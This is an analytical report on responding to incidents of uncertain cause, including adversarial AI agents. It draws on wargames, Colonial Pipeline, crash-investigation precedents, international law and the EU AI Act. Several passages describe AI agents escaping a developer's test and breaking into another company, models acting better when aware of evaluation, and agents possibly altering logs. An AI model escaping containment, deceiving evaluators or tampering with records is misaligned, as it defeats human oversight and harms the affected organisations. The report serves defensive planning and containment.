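In September 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri. It describes three games in which experts played cabinet members after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. AI was not a suspect, but the participants had different amounts of evidence about who was responsible. At the end, the researchers asked them whether the country was at war, and the playbook includes some of their answers.

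| Suspect | Attack | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Answered "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

In the Russia game, one security company blamed the Russian government, another suspected activist hackers possibly based in Romania, and the NSA had not reached a view. Some participants still wanted to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating, and one said that "we should be willing to jump the gun". Others wanted to wait, or to leave room to back down if the culprit turned out to be a criminal group.

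The six who thought the country was at war seem to have relied heavily on the political background, in which Russia was about to renew its offensive in Ukraine. They were right, because Russia was the attacker in the scenario. But the same reasoning made Iraq the leading suspect in Solar Sunrise, although the intruders were teenagers. The game can't show whether these participants were good at judging weak evidence or simply willing to act on it.

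The games also differed in the death toll and the suspect's military strength, as well as in confidence in attribution, so nobody can say how much of the difference in the answers came from the evidence. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and would like to run 30 to 40 more games that vary these factors separately.

The RAND participants wanted to know whether the attack was an accident. The CSIS participants did not raise the attacker's intent, and when the researchers asked about it, most said it didn't matter. In the China game, the player acting as NSA director wondered whether the attackers had meant to kill anyone, and the chief of staff replied that anybody who puts lye in drinking water knows people will die.

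Disregarding intent is reasonable when judging a government that orders its hackers to poison a city. It is much harder to justify when judging a company whose AI agents escaped from a test, because the company may not have chosen to attack anyone. CSIS's scenarios involved hostile states in the middle of confrontations and gave participants little reason to consider accidents, so the participants' indifference to intent probably wouldn't carry over to an AI incident.

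### Exercises in 2026

Most of the 2026 exercises with published descriptions told participants the cause or did not make it the main problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes US lawmakers practising their response to Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis. AI companies have rehearsed the aftermath of a major attack, but *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that they focused on the public's reaction.

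Some confusion remained even when the culprit was named. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which criminals used a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because they had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model, although their government had funded the developer and would have been embarrassed to turn against it.

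There may be relevant exercises that nobody has described in public. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly the year to October 2025, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

Organisers also have a practical reason to reveal the attacker. In a 2017 game about attacks on critical infrastructure, the organisers told participants who was behind each attack so that they could spend their time on the question the game was meant to study. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* acknowledges that this sacrificed realism. An exercise about deciding under uncertainty can't reveal the attacker in this way.

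### How much the exercises can establish

Exercises are a good way to find what a plan has left out. Robot Insurgency presented officials with uncontrolled agents more than a year before Hugging Face left such agents off its list of suspects. All four groups also ran into the conflict over China, which would be hard to discover by studying ordinary cyber incidents.

But the organisers had asked participants to consider who was responsible, so it is not surprising that attribution seemed central. Staff papers offered participants possible courses of action, and some of the apparent incompatibility may have come from those options. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

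The participants differed from the people who would handle a real crisis. Only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was an official, compared with one of the 12 people in the third. RAND chose many participants for their interest in AI, and the series title, "Day After Artificial General Intelligence", gave them all reason to suspect an AI before the first briefing.

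The report also summarizes the participants' discussion rather than measuring their decisions. RAND analysts identified the main issues from their observations and written notes. Smith and colleagues don't report how many participants blamed China in the first half, or how many changed their minds in the second. No real hospitals or trading relationships were at stake, so participants may have been bolder than they would be in a real crisis.

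None of this makes the exercise a failure, since Girven describes its goal as preparedness, not prediction. The danger is that others will treat it as a prediction. Lawson (2026) complains in *The Day After 2* that news media treat catastrophe scenarios as evidence of the threat they describe. Robot Insurgency does not show that rogue agents are likely to kill 26 people in Los Angeles, or that officials would blame China for the deaths.

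### Measuring mistakes

To learn how often officials get the cause wrong, organisers would need to vary the true cause between runs. The same first reports could turn out to describe a Chinese attack in one run, a rogue AI in another and a faulty software update in a third. Participants would privately write down a probability for each cause and choose a response, then do so again after each new piece of evidence. Organisers could then count missed attacks and false alarms, and see which evidence had changed people's minds.

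Tantalus, a deterrence game described in Booth and Reddie's *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026), already records decisions in much this way. Players choose an action, receive threats from other players and may then change their choice. Comparing the two choices shows whether a threat worked. The researchers collected data from 394 games with 1,090 players, although they acknowledge that real policymakers may behave differently.

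If four groups in an exercise all avoided a particular mistake, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. With 40 groups, the upper limit would fall to about 7%. But if organisers divided the 40 groups equally among malfunction, misuse and adversarial AI behaviour, each cause would have only about 13 groups and an upper limit of about 21%. Adding people to each group would help less than adding groups, because people who discuss a crisis together influence one another.

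Choosing the evidence is harder. If the reports are the same whatever the cause, participants can only guess, and the exercise measures which cause they tend to assume. If the reports differ, the error rate depends on how obvious the organisers made the clues. The organisers could reduce this problem by using records from real incidents with the names removed, such as the login and pump failure in Illinois or the traces that Hugging Face had before it heard from OpenAI. Participants who recognised the case would have to skip that run.

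A well-designed series could show which procedure leads to fewer mistakes, but not how often responders err in real life, because that also depends on how common each cause is. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes such a comparison for analysts of online manipulation, in which one group would try to identify the culprit first and others would use different methods. The organisers would count premature attributions, among other things. A similar exercise for AI incidents could compare officials who begin with attribution against those who begin with steps that do not depend on the cause, and penalise both groups for services they shut down unnecessarily.

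## First steps that do not depend on the cause

Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted "no-regret" options for a whole country. A single utility or company can also act before anyone identifies the cause. It can isolate the affected systems, revoke credentials, preserve records where the incident cannot affect them, switch to communications it trusts, and ask AI developers to check their own activity.

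| Step | If it is a malfunction | If it is misuse | If it is adversarial AI behaviour | Cost if there was only a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate affected systems | Keeps the fault from spreading | Cuts the attacker's connection | Keeps agents from reaching other machines | Lost service until staff reconnect, which can be enormous |
| Revoke credentials | Stops a runaway program's commands, but little else | Shuts out anyone using stolen passwords or keys | Removes access that agents had or have collected | Hours of reissuing, and automatic processes that stop working |
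| Preserve records elsewhere | Saves what engineers need to find the fault | Saves evidence that an attacker might wipe | Saves transcripts that agents might alter | Storage, staff time and a short delay to the repair |
| Move to trusted communications | Helps only if the fault has hit the usual channels | Hides the plan from an intruder | Hides the plan from the agents | Some confusion and missed messages |
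| Ask AI developers to check | May reveal a bad update or other customers with the same fault | May reveal the attacker's account | May reveal the agents' owner and their reasoning | A few phone calls |

Most of this is ordinary security practice, but the official guidance is written mainly for attacks. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) covers confirmed malicious activity and excludes incidents that staff believe were purely unintentional. At 2 a.m., the water utility's duty officer could not say whether that playbook applied. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) is broader and notes that anomalies can have harmless or malicious causes, but its containment advice also mostly concerns attackers.

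### Isolating systems and revoking credentials

Isolation is the step that does the most good whichever of the three causes is responsible, but it is also the most likely to cause harm. CISA advises responders to consider how isolation will affect services, how long it will last and whether it will damage evidence. The utility could block the agents' commands to the affected pumping stations but leave the pressure sensors connected, so that crews working by hand can still monitor the pressure. How much more to disconnect depends on the expected loss from each option.

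NIST suggests considering how long a containment measure should stay in place, such as a few hours, two weeks or permanently. An end date is useful when the cause is unknown, because somebody then has to decide whether the isolation is still justified. That date should trigger a review rather than an automatic reconnection, because a hostile agent could wait for the reconnection.

NIST also suggests authorising outside companies, such as cloud providers, to contain some incidents automatically. A utility whose agents run on a vendor's computers could arrange in advance for the vendor to pause them after one phone call. The vendor would need to verify the caller's identity, or an attacker could use the arrangement to pause the agents.

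Revoking credentials helps less if the cause is a fault, but it is worth doing early because the log alone seldom shows whether somebody has stolen them. CISA's list includes administrators' passwords, private keys and the secrets that programs use to log in to one another. Replacing the programs' secrets can itself do damage, because a pressure alarm that logs in with an old key may stop working. Staff should therefore start with the agents' own credentials, then replace the others from a machine the agents have never been able to use.

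### Keeping records and plans out of reach

Switching a computer off erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. CISA advises copying both the memory and the disk when a machine needs forensic analysis, and keeping a detailed log of the evidence. So disconnecting a machine from the network is usually better than turning it off, at least until somebody has made the copies.

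To investigate an incident involving an AI agent, investigators need the transcript, the exact version of the model, its instructions, any notes it kept between tasks, and the documents and tool results it read. The vendor may hold several of these and may delete them on a schedule, so the duty officer should ask in the first call that everything be kept. Copies should be stored where neither the agents nor the usual administrator accounts can change them. Preserving these records is the easiest of the five steps to justify, because engineers fixing a fault need nearly the same records as police looking for a criminal.

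NIST also recommends recording what the responders do, and accepts a paper logbook for this. Paper is slow to search, but an AI agent cannot read or rewrite it.

CISA advises agencies to prepare communication channels outside the affected network, work from specially secured computers and warn the users of compromised machines by phone instead of email. Moving from chat to a video call does not keep the discussion from the agents if an AI assistant transcribes the meeting and saves the notes where they can read them.

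### Asking AI developers to check

NIST recommends that organisations give outsiders a way to report incidents and take those reports seriously. One of its examples is a caller who claims that one of the organisation's computers is attacking the caller's systems. In July 2026, Hugging Face could have made that call to OpenAI if it had known whose agents were involved.

A victim that doesn't know whose AI was involved can send several developers the times of the intrusion, the addresses the intruder used and a few distinctive file names, and ask each developer whether any of these appear in the records of its tests, its internal agents or its customers' accounts. This would cover both a runaway test and a criminal customer without accusing anyone of either.

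A match in the developer's records would solve much of the problem, but the developer may find none because it searched the wrong records. OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the break-in at Hugging Face, so if OpenAI had only looked quickly at its alerts on 13 July, it might have honestly but wrongly denied involvement. The victim should ask which logs the developer searched and whether they included internal tests. The victim should also withhold anything that would help an attacker, such as working passwords, in case the intruder can read the developer's email.

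### Watching an intruder or removing it

CISA's playbook, like the joint advisory described earlier, warns defenders against removing a human intruder too soon. An intruder often has several hidden ways into a network, and can use any that defenders miss to return to machines they thought were clean. But the intruder may do more damage while defenders look for the remaining ways in.

NIST tells responders to balance a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker. It warns that deliberate delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or compromise other systems. It also recommends talking to the legal department before redirecting the attacker to a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment) for observation.

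Watching an intruder before removing it is worthwhile if this prevents more damage than the intruder does in the meantime. As a rough example, suppose that removing the intruder tonight has a 40% chance of missing a hidden way in, and that two days of watching would reduce this to 10%. If the intruder's return would do 50 units of damage, watching prevents 15 units on average, so it is worthwhile if the intruder does less than about 0.3 units an hour over the two days. A patient spy copying a few documents might stay below that rate. An agent doing five units of damage an hour would cancel the benefit in three hours.

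That calculation assumes there is an intruder. Under the duty officer's first estimate, there was a 30% chance of either misuse or adversarial AI behaviour. Even if watching were equally useful in both cases, its average benefit would fall to 4.5 units, and the highest tolerable rate of damage to about 0.1 units an hour. The damage continues whatever the cause, but watching reveals hidden access only if somebody has hidden it. Uncertainty about the cause is therefore a reason to act sooner, at least when the system controls something physical. (The figures are invented, but this conclusion doesn't depend on their exact size.)

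In a sandbox, defenders can watch an intruder without leaving it free to do damage, but CISA limits this technique to advanced security teams. A sandbox may also reveal less about an AI agent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. An agent that recognises the sandbox might behave well there, and investigators might then think the incident was a misunderstanding.

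If the agents run on machines that the operator or its vendor controls, staff can pause them instead. Unlike a human intruder, who immediately notices a lost connection, a paused model cannot notice the pause or react to it, and its transcript and notes stay where they are. But copies running elsewhere may notice that the paused ones have gone silent, so staff should pause every known copy at the same moment. They can then look for hidden access without the pressure falling any further.

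A free tool that CISA released in 2025 matches investigators' findings with suitable countermeasures and helps them draft a removal plan within minutes. The countermeasures correspond to known attacker techniques, so responders still need to establish that they are dealing with something that behaves like an attacker.

### Colonial Pipeline

Isolation does the most harm when it stops a service people need. Colonial Pipeline's network runs for more than 5,500 miles through the southern and eastern United States and carries over 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel, jet fuel and other products a day. On 7 May 2021, the company learned that DarkSide, a criminal group based in Russia, had encrypted its business computers and wanted a ransom.

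*Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes the attack on Colonial Pipeline. The attackers logged in through an old remote-access account that the company had not intended to keep in use. They stole nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours before locking the computers. Colonial then disconnected its operational systems to keep the attackers from reaching them through the business network, and this stopped the pipeline.

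The staff had a good idea of the cause, because the attackers had asked for money, but they did not know how far the attackers had got. A responder who knows the cause but not the extent of the attack faces much the same decision as one who knows neither.

Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May after a five-day shutdown. JD Supra describes a "five-day ransomware attack" that began on 29 April, but the shutdown started more than a week after that date. The pipeline supplied some 45% of the East Coast's fuel and would normally have carried about 500 million gallons in those five days. People panic-bought petrol, many filling stations ran out and prices rose.

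Joseph Blount, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, also paid the ransom of 75 bitcoins, then worth $4.4 million. He defended the payment as a way to end the shortages (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*). The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins.

The case for the shutdown is that staff could not rule out an intruder in the pipeline's controls, who might have caused a spill or a fire. A shortage is unpleasant, but a company can end it by restarting the pumps. Blount told Congress that stopping was "absolutely the right decision", according to *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*. Senator Rob Portman, who questioned the company's security and its ransom payment, still called disconnecting the systems an appropriate response.

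The argument against the shutdown is that it did more visible harm than the attack. The company's investigators later found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. The shutdown also let criminals with a stolen password affect the whole East Coast. An attacker who knows that an operator will react this way can stop a pipeline without access to its controls.

The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) inspected Colonial's control rooms in 2020 and soon afterwards told the company of apparent violations, including poor planning for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand. In May 2022 it proposed penalties of $986,400 and alleged that this lack of planning had contributed to the national effects of the shutdown, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*.

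The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*, questioning whether forcing an operator to run a pipeline manually serves safety when the operator would prefer to assess the situation first. This is a reasonable worry. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021) puts Colonial's workforce at about 950, or roughly one employee for every six miles of pipe, and tired people turning valves by hand can cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. But it is a weak argument against having a plan, since a plan lets the operator choose whether to run manually.

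Stopping the pipeline seems right given what the staff knew that morning. Keeping it shut for five days is harder to defend, and the length of the shutdown depended on decisions the company had made long before the attack. If a faulty update had locked the same computers, a cautious operator might well have disconnected the same systems and caused the same queues. Isolation can therefore be the right step under all three causes, but only if someone has prepared beforehand to keep the disruption tolerable.

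### Plans for AI emergencies

Several recent proposals deal specifically with AI emergencies, but they are of limited help to a responder who doesn't yet know the cause.

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and warns that firewalls and similar defences may be insufficient against an advanced AI. It recommends sensible preparations, such as agreed criteria for detection, escalation procedures that developers rehearse, protected channels for whistleblowers and containment measures that are "rapid and flexible". These would help a duty officer if they were in place before an incident, but the report offers little guidance on what to do first once one has begun.

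Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, propose a warning system with clearer thresholds. It uses seven indicators of possible loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (an emergency in which control has failed and harm is widespread). One sign of level 4 is the presence of three or more indicators in a single case.

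These levels describe the general state of AI risk more than any one incident, and the institute leaves concrete mitigation to later publications. The indicators are also hard to use while the cause is unknown. An outsider might observe an agent acquiring resources without permission, but a person with stolen credentials would leave similar traces. To identify scheming, which the paper defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, a responder must judge what the system was trying to do. The July agents arguably showed at least three of the indicators, yet Hugging Face could not have established this without OpenAI's transcripts. A responder who waits for level 4 before acting may therefore have to wait until the investigation is finished.

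Gruetzemacher's framework has the most detail on containment. The paper argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor, but its measures depend on the cause of the incident, which it leaves others to identify.

Even so, a responder can combine the two kinds of response. At the lowest of the framework's three severity classes, which covers measures up to shutting down a single data centre, both include isolating the affected system and differ mainly over restarting. The responder could trip the circuit breaker quickly, as Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents, and then restart systems only in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis, which the paper considers prudent after any loss-of-control incident. This delays recovery from a simple fault but avoids immediately returning control to a hostile agent.

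Gruetzemacher also proposes that officials move to a more drastic class of containment once the incident has done about as much damage as the containment would. This threshold is a useful check on panic, but officials should compare the damage from containment with the damage still to come. Past damage is a reason for a shutdown only if it helps predict how much more will follow. An outbreak that is doubling every hour may justify drastic action even if it has done little harm so far, whereas a terrible accident that is already over does not.

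A fourth approach is to plan the first 72 hours of an AI incident around who may decide what. The developer secures its logs, notes the model's version and instructions, pauses the affected model if it can, and reports what it observed separately from what it infers. In the report, it ranks competing explanations, lists missing evidence and records any disagreement among the investigators. An independent evaluator can challenge the developer's account, and accountable officials decide which burdens the public should bear. If there may be a foreign connection, officials use an existing technical channel before they accuse anyone in public.

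This is the only one of the four approaches that directly addresses what to do while the cause is unknown. Separating technical judgement from public decisions also makes sense, because the developer has the best evidence but also the strongest reasons to prefer a harmless explanation. However, the approach works best when a developer has noticed odd behaviour in its own model. Hugging Face had an intruder and no developer to assign the first tasks to. Agents can also enter dozens of machines over a weekend, so the victim would still need to isolate systems and replace credentials during the three days before the first report was ready.

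### Writing down the working hypothesis

The five early steps do not settle decisions that depend on the cause, such as when to restart the agents and whom to accuse. Responders need a working explanation in the meantime, but they may forget that it is provisional, as the Illinois fusion center's readers did when its note described an intrusion as a fact.

A short form could reduce that danger. The duty officer might fill it in like this, on paper, 40 minutes after the pressure began to fall:

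| Field | Entry at 2:40 a.m. |
|---|---|
| What staff have observed | Agents lowered the pressure at several stations from 2:00, with valid credentials and no order from an operator |
| Working hypothesis | Last night's update mixed up two units of pressure (65%) |
| Rivals | Somebody planted an instruction or stole credentials (20%); the agents are saving electricity and suppressing the alarm (10%); something else (5%) |
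| Evidence that would change it | Gaps in the logs; a maintenance ticket containing commands; reasoning that mentions the alarm; the same update working normally at another utility |
| Who has that evidence | The control-room engineer; the vendor's night desk; the other utility |
| Steps taken whatever the cause | Crews are supplying the hospital by hand; the agents cannot command the affected stations; staff are copying the logs and using phones |
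| Steps that must wait | Restarting the agents at those stations; accusing anyone |
| Next review | 3:30 a.m., or at once if any of the listed evidence arrives |
| Who decided, and who disagrees | The duty officer; the night engineer thinks an intruder is more likely |

The 5% for "something else" is included because Hugging Face's list of suspects left out the right one. The exact number hardly matters, but an empty line on the form reminds people that the list may be incomplete and gives them somewhere to write an unusual idea.

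The most useful entry is the evidence that would change the hypothesis, and responders should write it before they investigate. Someone who has already decided that gaps in the logs would point away from a fault will find it harder to dismiss those gaps an hour later. If OpenAI's on-call staff had recorded on 27 June that agents taking over the package server would change their minds, the people who discovered that takeover on 5 July would have had a reason to reconsider letting the test continue. This assumes they would have read the form, so each new shift should start by reading it.

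The officer should schedule the review before the next decision that is hard to reverse. At the utility, that decision might be whether to restart the agents when the hand crews need relief. Even if the review ends with the same hypothesis, the officer should record the new probabilities beside the old ones and keep the old ones legible.

The form takes time, which is a reason to keep it to one page and to start the urgent steps before filling it in. A more serious objection is that naming a favourite explanation so early may make people cling to it. But responders will have a favourite whether or not they write it down, and writing it down at least lets the night engineer see it and disagree with it.

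## Laws and agencies that need the cause to be named

The duty officer's form can leave the cause open until the next review, but officials often have to name one sooner because many legal powers apply only to a crime, a defect or an attack by a state. Who leads the investigation, whether a government may retaliate and whether a developer has to report an incident can all depend on the cause before anyone can establish it.

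### When the safety board hands over to the FBI

The United States has a rule for who leads an air-crash investigation before the cause is known. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that looks for causes rather than people to blame, leads from the start. It must give investigative priority to the FBI if the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, determines that circumstances "reasonably indicate" that an intentional criminal act may have caused the crash.

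That threshold is low, since it requires only reasonable signs of a possible crime. A low threshold is workable because a handover doesn't end the safety investigation. The board keeps its authority to continue, so if the FBI finds no crime, the board will still have been looking for the fault. Even before a handover, if a federal police agency suspects a crime, the board has to make sure the evidence is preserved.

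Which agency leads matters because the two treat the companies involved differently. The safety board invites the airline and the manufacturer to take part, since they know the aircraft best, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A criminal investigator may have to treat the same companies as suspects. After an AI incident, the developer would likewise be both a source of expertise and a possible suspect. METR and Redwood could study the July agents because OpenAI gave them transcripts and office space, and its engineers might have been less forthcoming with the FBI.

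The safety board can also finish its work without determining intent. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts in October 1999, killing 217 people, the evidence pointed towards deliberate action by a relief pilot. The board prepared to hand the case to the FBI, but Egypt objected and the board kept it. In 2002 the board concluded that the pilot's control inputs had caused the crash, but it could not determine the reason for them. Egypt still blamed a mechanical fault. The best available account of the July agents is likewise more certain about what they did than why.

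An air crash is over when the investigators arrive, but an AI agent may still be running, so somebody also has to lead the containment. A 2016 presidential directive on major cyber incidents offers a better model for containment. It divides the lead by task instead of by cause. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, pursues the attacker while the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim, and both can start at once. Neither task includes working out why an AI system misbehaved. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government clarify which agencies are responsible for AI emergencies and agree in advance on triggers for its emergency plans.

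### TWA Flight 800

Congress wrote the handover rule in 2000, after an investigation went badly without it. On 17 July 1996 a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The Atlanta Olympics were two days away, and a truck bomb had killed 19 American airmen in Saudi Arabia three weeks earlier. Many witnesses reported a streak of light, which suggested a missile. The law at the time gave the safety board priority, but the FBI opened a criminal investigation and sent hundreds of agents.

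The two inquiries soon hindered each other, most seriously over the witnesses. A federal prosecutor told the safety board not to interview them. The FBI later let the board's staff read its interview documents, but at first did not let them make copies or take notes. The documents were mostly agents' summaries, not transcripts, and the agents had been looking for a missile. The board could not study the accounts properly until the FBI had finished, and by then new interviews would have been of doubtful value. The board eventually concluded that most of the people who saw a streak had probably seen burning fuel from the aircraft after the first explosion.

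Laboratory tests also found traces of explosives on a few pieces of wreckage. This looked like strong evidence of a bomb, but the pieces lacked the damage one would have caused. The traces may have come from an exercise for bomb-sniffing dogs, which police had apparently held on the same aircraft weeks before.

The FBI suspended its investigation in November 1997, after 16 months, having found no evidence of a crime. The safety board did not report until August 2000 that vapour in the centre fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. Its investigation cost about $40 million, a record at the time. Nobody can say how much of the cost or delay came from friction with the FBI, since engineers had to recover most of the aircraft from the seabed and rebuild part of it in any case. The lasting damage was probably to trust, as people who believe a missile hit the aircraft still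 cite the FBI's control of the witnesses as evidence of a cover-up.

The FBI had decent reasons for what it did. If the cause had been a bomb, prosecutors would have needed evidence that could stand up in court, and a bomb was a serious possibility in the first weeks. The criminal inquiry also didn't stop the safety work. In December 1996, while the FBI was still looking for a bomber, the board recommended measures to reduce explosive vapour in fuel tanks, which would have been good advice even if somebody had bombed Flight 800. The mistake was to let one inquiry control evidence that both needed. The same mistake could easily happen after an AI incident, because whoever holds the transcripts can delay everyone else's access to them.

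### Retaliation needs a responsible state

The FBI could investigate for 16 months and then say that there was no crime. A government that retaliates against another country can't back out as easily, and international law is correspondingly stricter about naming the cause first.

A state may use countermeasures to make another state stop breaking international law. These are acts that would normally break international law themselves, such as suspending a treaty obligation or, possibly, disabling servers in the other country. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which aren't a treaty but which courts often follow. A state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrongful act. It must normally ask that state to stop first, and the measures must be proportionate, must not involve force and must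 be reversible where possible. A state that targets the wrong culprit may itself have broken international law.

The restriction exists because countermeasures are meant to change a government's unlawful behaviour, and there is no such behaviour to change when the government is innocent.

International law permits force in self-defence only in response to an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States argued that it had destroyed Iranian platforms partly because an Iranian mine had damaged one of its warships in 1988. The International Court of Justice found in 2003 that the evidence about the mine was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the claim of self-defence.

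No treaty specifies how sure a state must be. Many scholars argue that a state should have "clear and convincing" evidence before it uses force, a standard lower than criminal proof but well above a balance of probabilities. The US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said in 2016 that a state judges the facts for itself and must act reasonably, but doesn't need absolute certainty or have to publish its evidence. Britain's attorney general also said in 2018 that states have no legal duty to disclose their evidence. This lets governments protect their sources, but outsiders often can't check whether a state met any standard.

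A stricter standard of proof for graver responses is consistent with the loss table used for the water utility. Bombing a port should require stronger proof than suspending a minor agreement.

### When there is nobody to name

A state that can't identify an attacker may still defend its own networks, ask other governments for help and investigate. It may also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as cutting off aid or expelling diplomats. The law doesn't require proof for these unfriendly steps, although they make little sense without a suspect.

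A state in serious danger may also plead necessity without showing that anyone was at fault. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, in what were then international waters, and began leaking oil. Britain bombed the Liberian-registered wreck to burn the remaining oil. The International Law Commission later used the bombing as an example of necessity.

By analogy, a government might disable a foreign server from which AI agents were attacking its hospitals without first finding out who had sent them. Germany and the Netherlands have both accepted that necessity can apply to cyber operations. The danger must be grave and imminent, there must be no other way to avert it, and the act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. A state that helped to cause the danger can't plead necessity. The requirement that there be no other way would rule out many early responses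 to an AI incident, because the government could phone the server's owner instead, which is often better.

### An AI system that nobody told to attack

Suppose investigators trace the agents to a laboratory abroad, and the laboratory truthfully says that they escaped from a test. Whether that country's government is responsible depends first on who runs the laboratory.

If the agents belong to the country's armed forces, the state probably can't escape responsibility by saying that the agents disobeyed. States are responsible for their officials even when the officials exceed their orders, and it would be odd to treat soldiers' software more leniently. International law doesn't generally require intent, although particular rules may. Whether the right of self-defence depends on the attacker's intent is disputed. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice noted the lack of evidence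 that the mines were aimed specifically at the United States, which suggests that an accident might not count as an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts took the opposite view and considered only scale and effects. Even on their view, force must be necessary, which would be hard to show if the government was already shutting the agents down.

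The conduct of a private company's agents counts as the state's only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. A Chinese company's runaway test would not normally be an act of China, just as OpenAI's was not an act of the United States.

The government would still have duties of its own. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters killed 44 British sailors, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania liable because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The ruling suggests that a government that learns of escaped AI agents should warn the victims and take reasonable steps to stop the attack. Some governments, including the US government, doubt that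 this duty binds states in cyberspace, and a 2015 UN expert report listed it only as a voluntary norm.

If the duty does apply, sending the foreign government the details of an intrusion has legal value because the government then knows about it. If the government does nothing, its inaction may justify countermeasures, even if nobody ever learns why the agents acted.

### What European law requires

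Domestic AI law mostly requires companies to report and reduce risks. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, does not depend on intent. It covers any incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly causes any of several harms, including death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

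Providers of high-risk AI systems, including some used to run water supplies, must report such incidents under Article 73. The deadlines run once the provider finds a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so it needs a partial answer about the cause. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later, which lets it report while still investigating. The Act also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. This protects the evidence whether the incident was an accident, human misuse or hostile action by the AI.

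The water utility would still be unsure whether its incident meets the definition. If crews restore the hospital's supply by hand within an hour, the disruption may be serious but is hardly irreversible. The start date is also less certain than the wording. The European Commission gave it as August 2026 when it published draft guidance, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems.

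Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", under an article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That is sensible, because a company that would incriminate itself by reporting early has a reason to wait until it is sure.

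OpenAI notified the EU about the July intrusion, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

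### The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission can also investigate whether a developer broke its duties, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their annual sales. In such a case, the Commission examines whether the company properly assessed and reduced its risks. The agents' motives would matter only as evidence of what the company should have foreseen.

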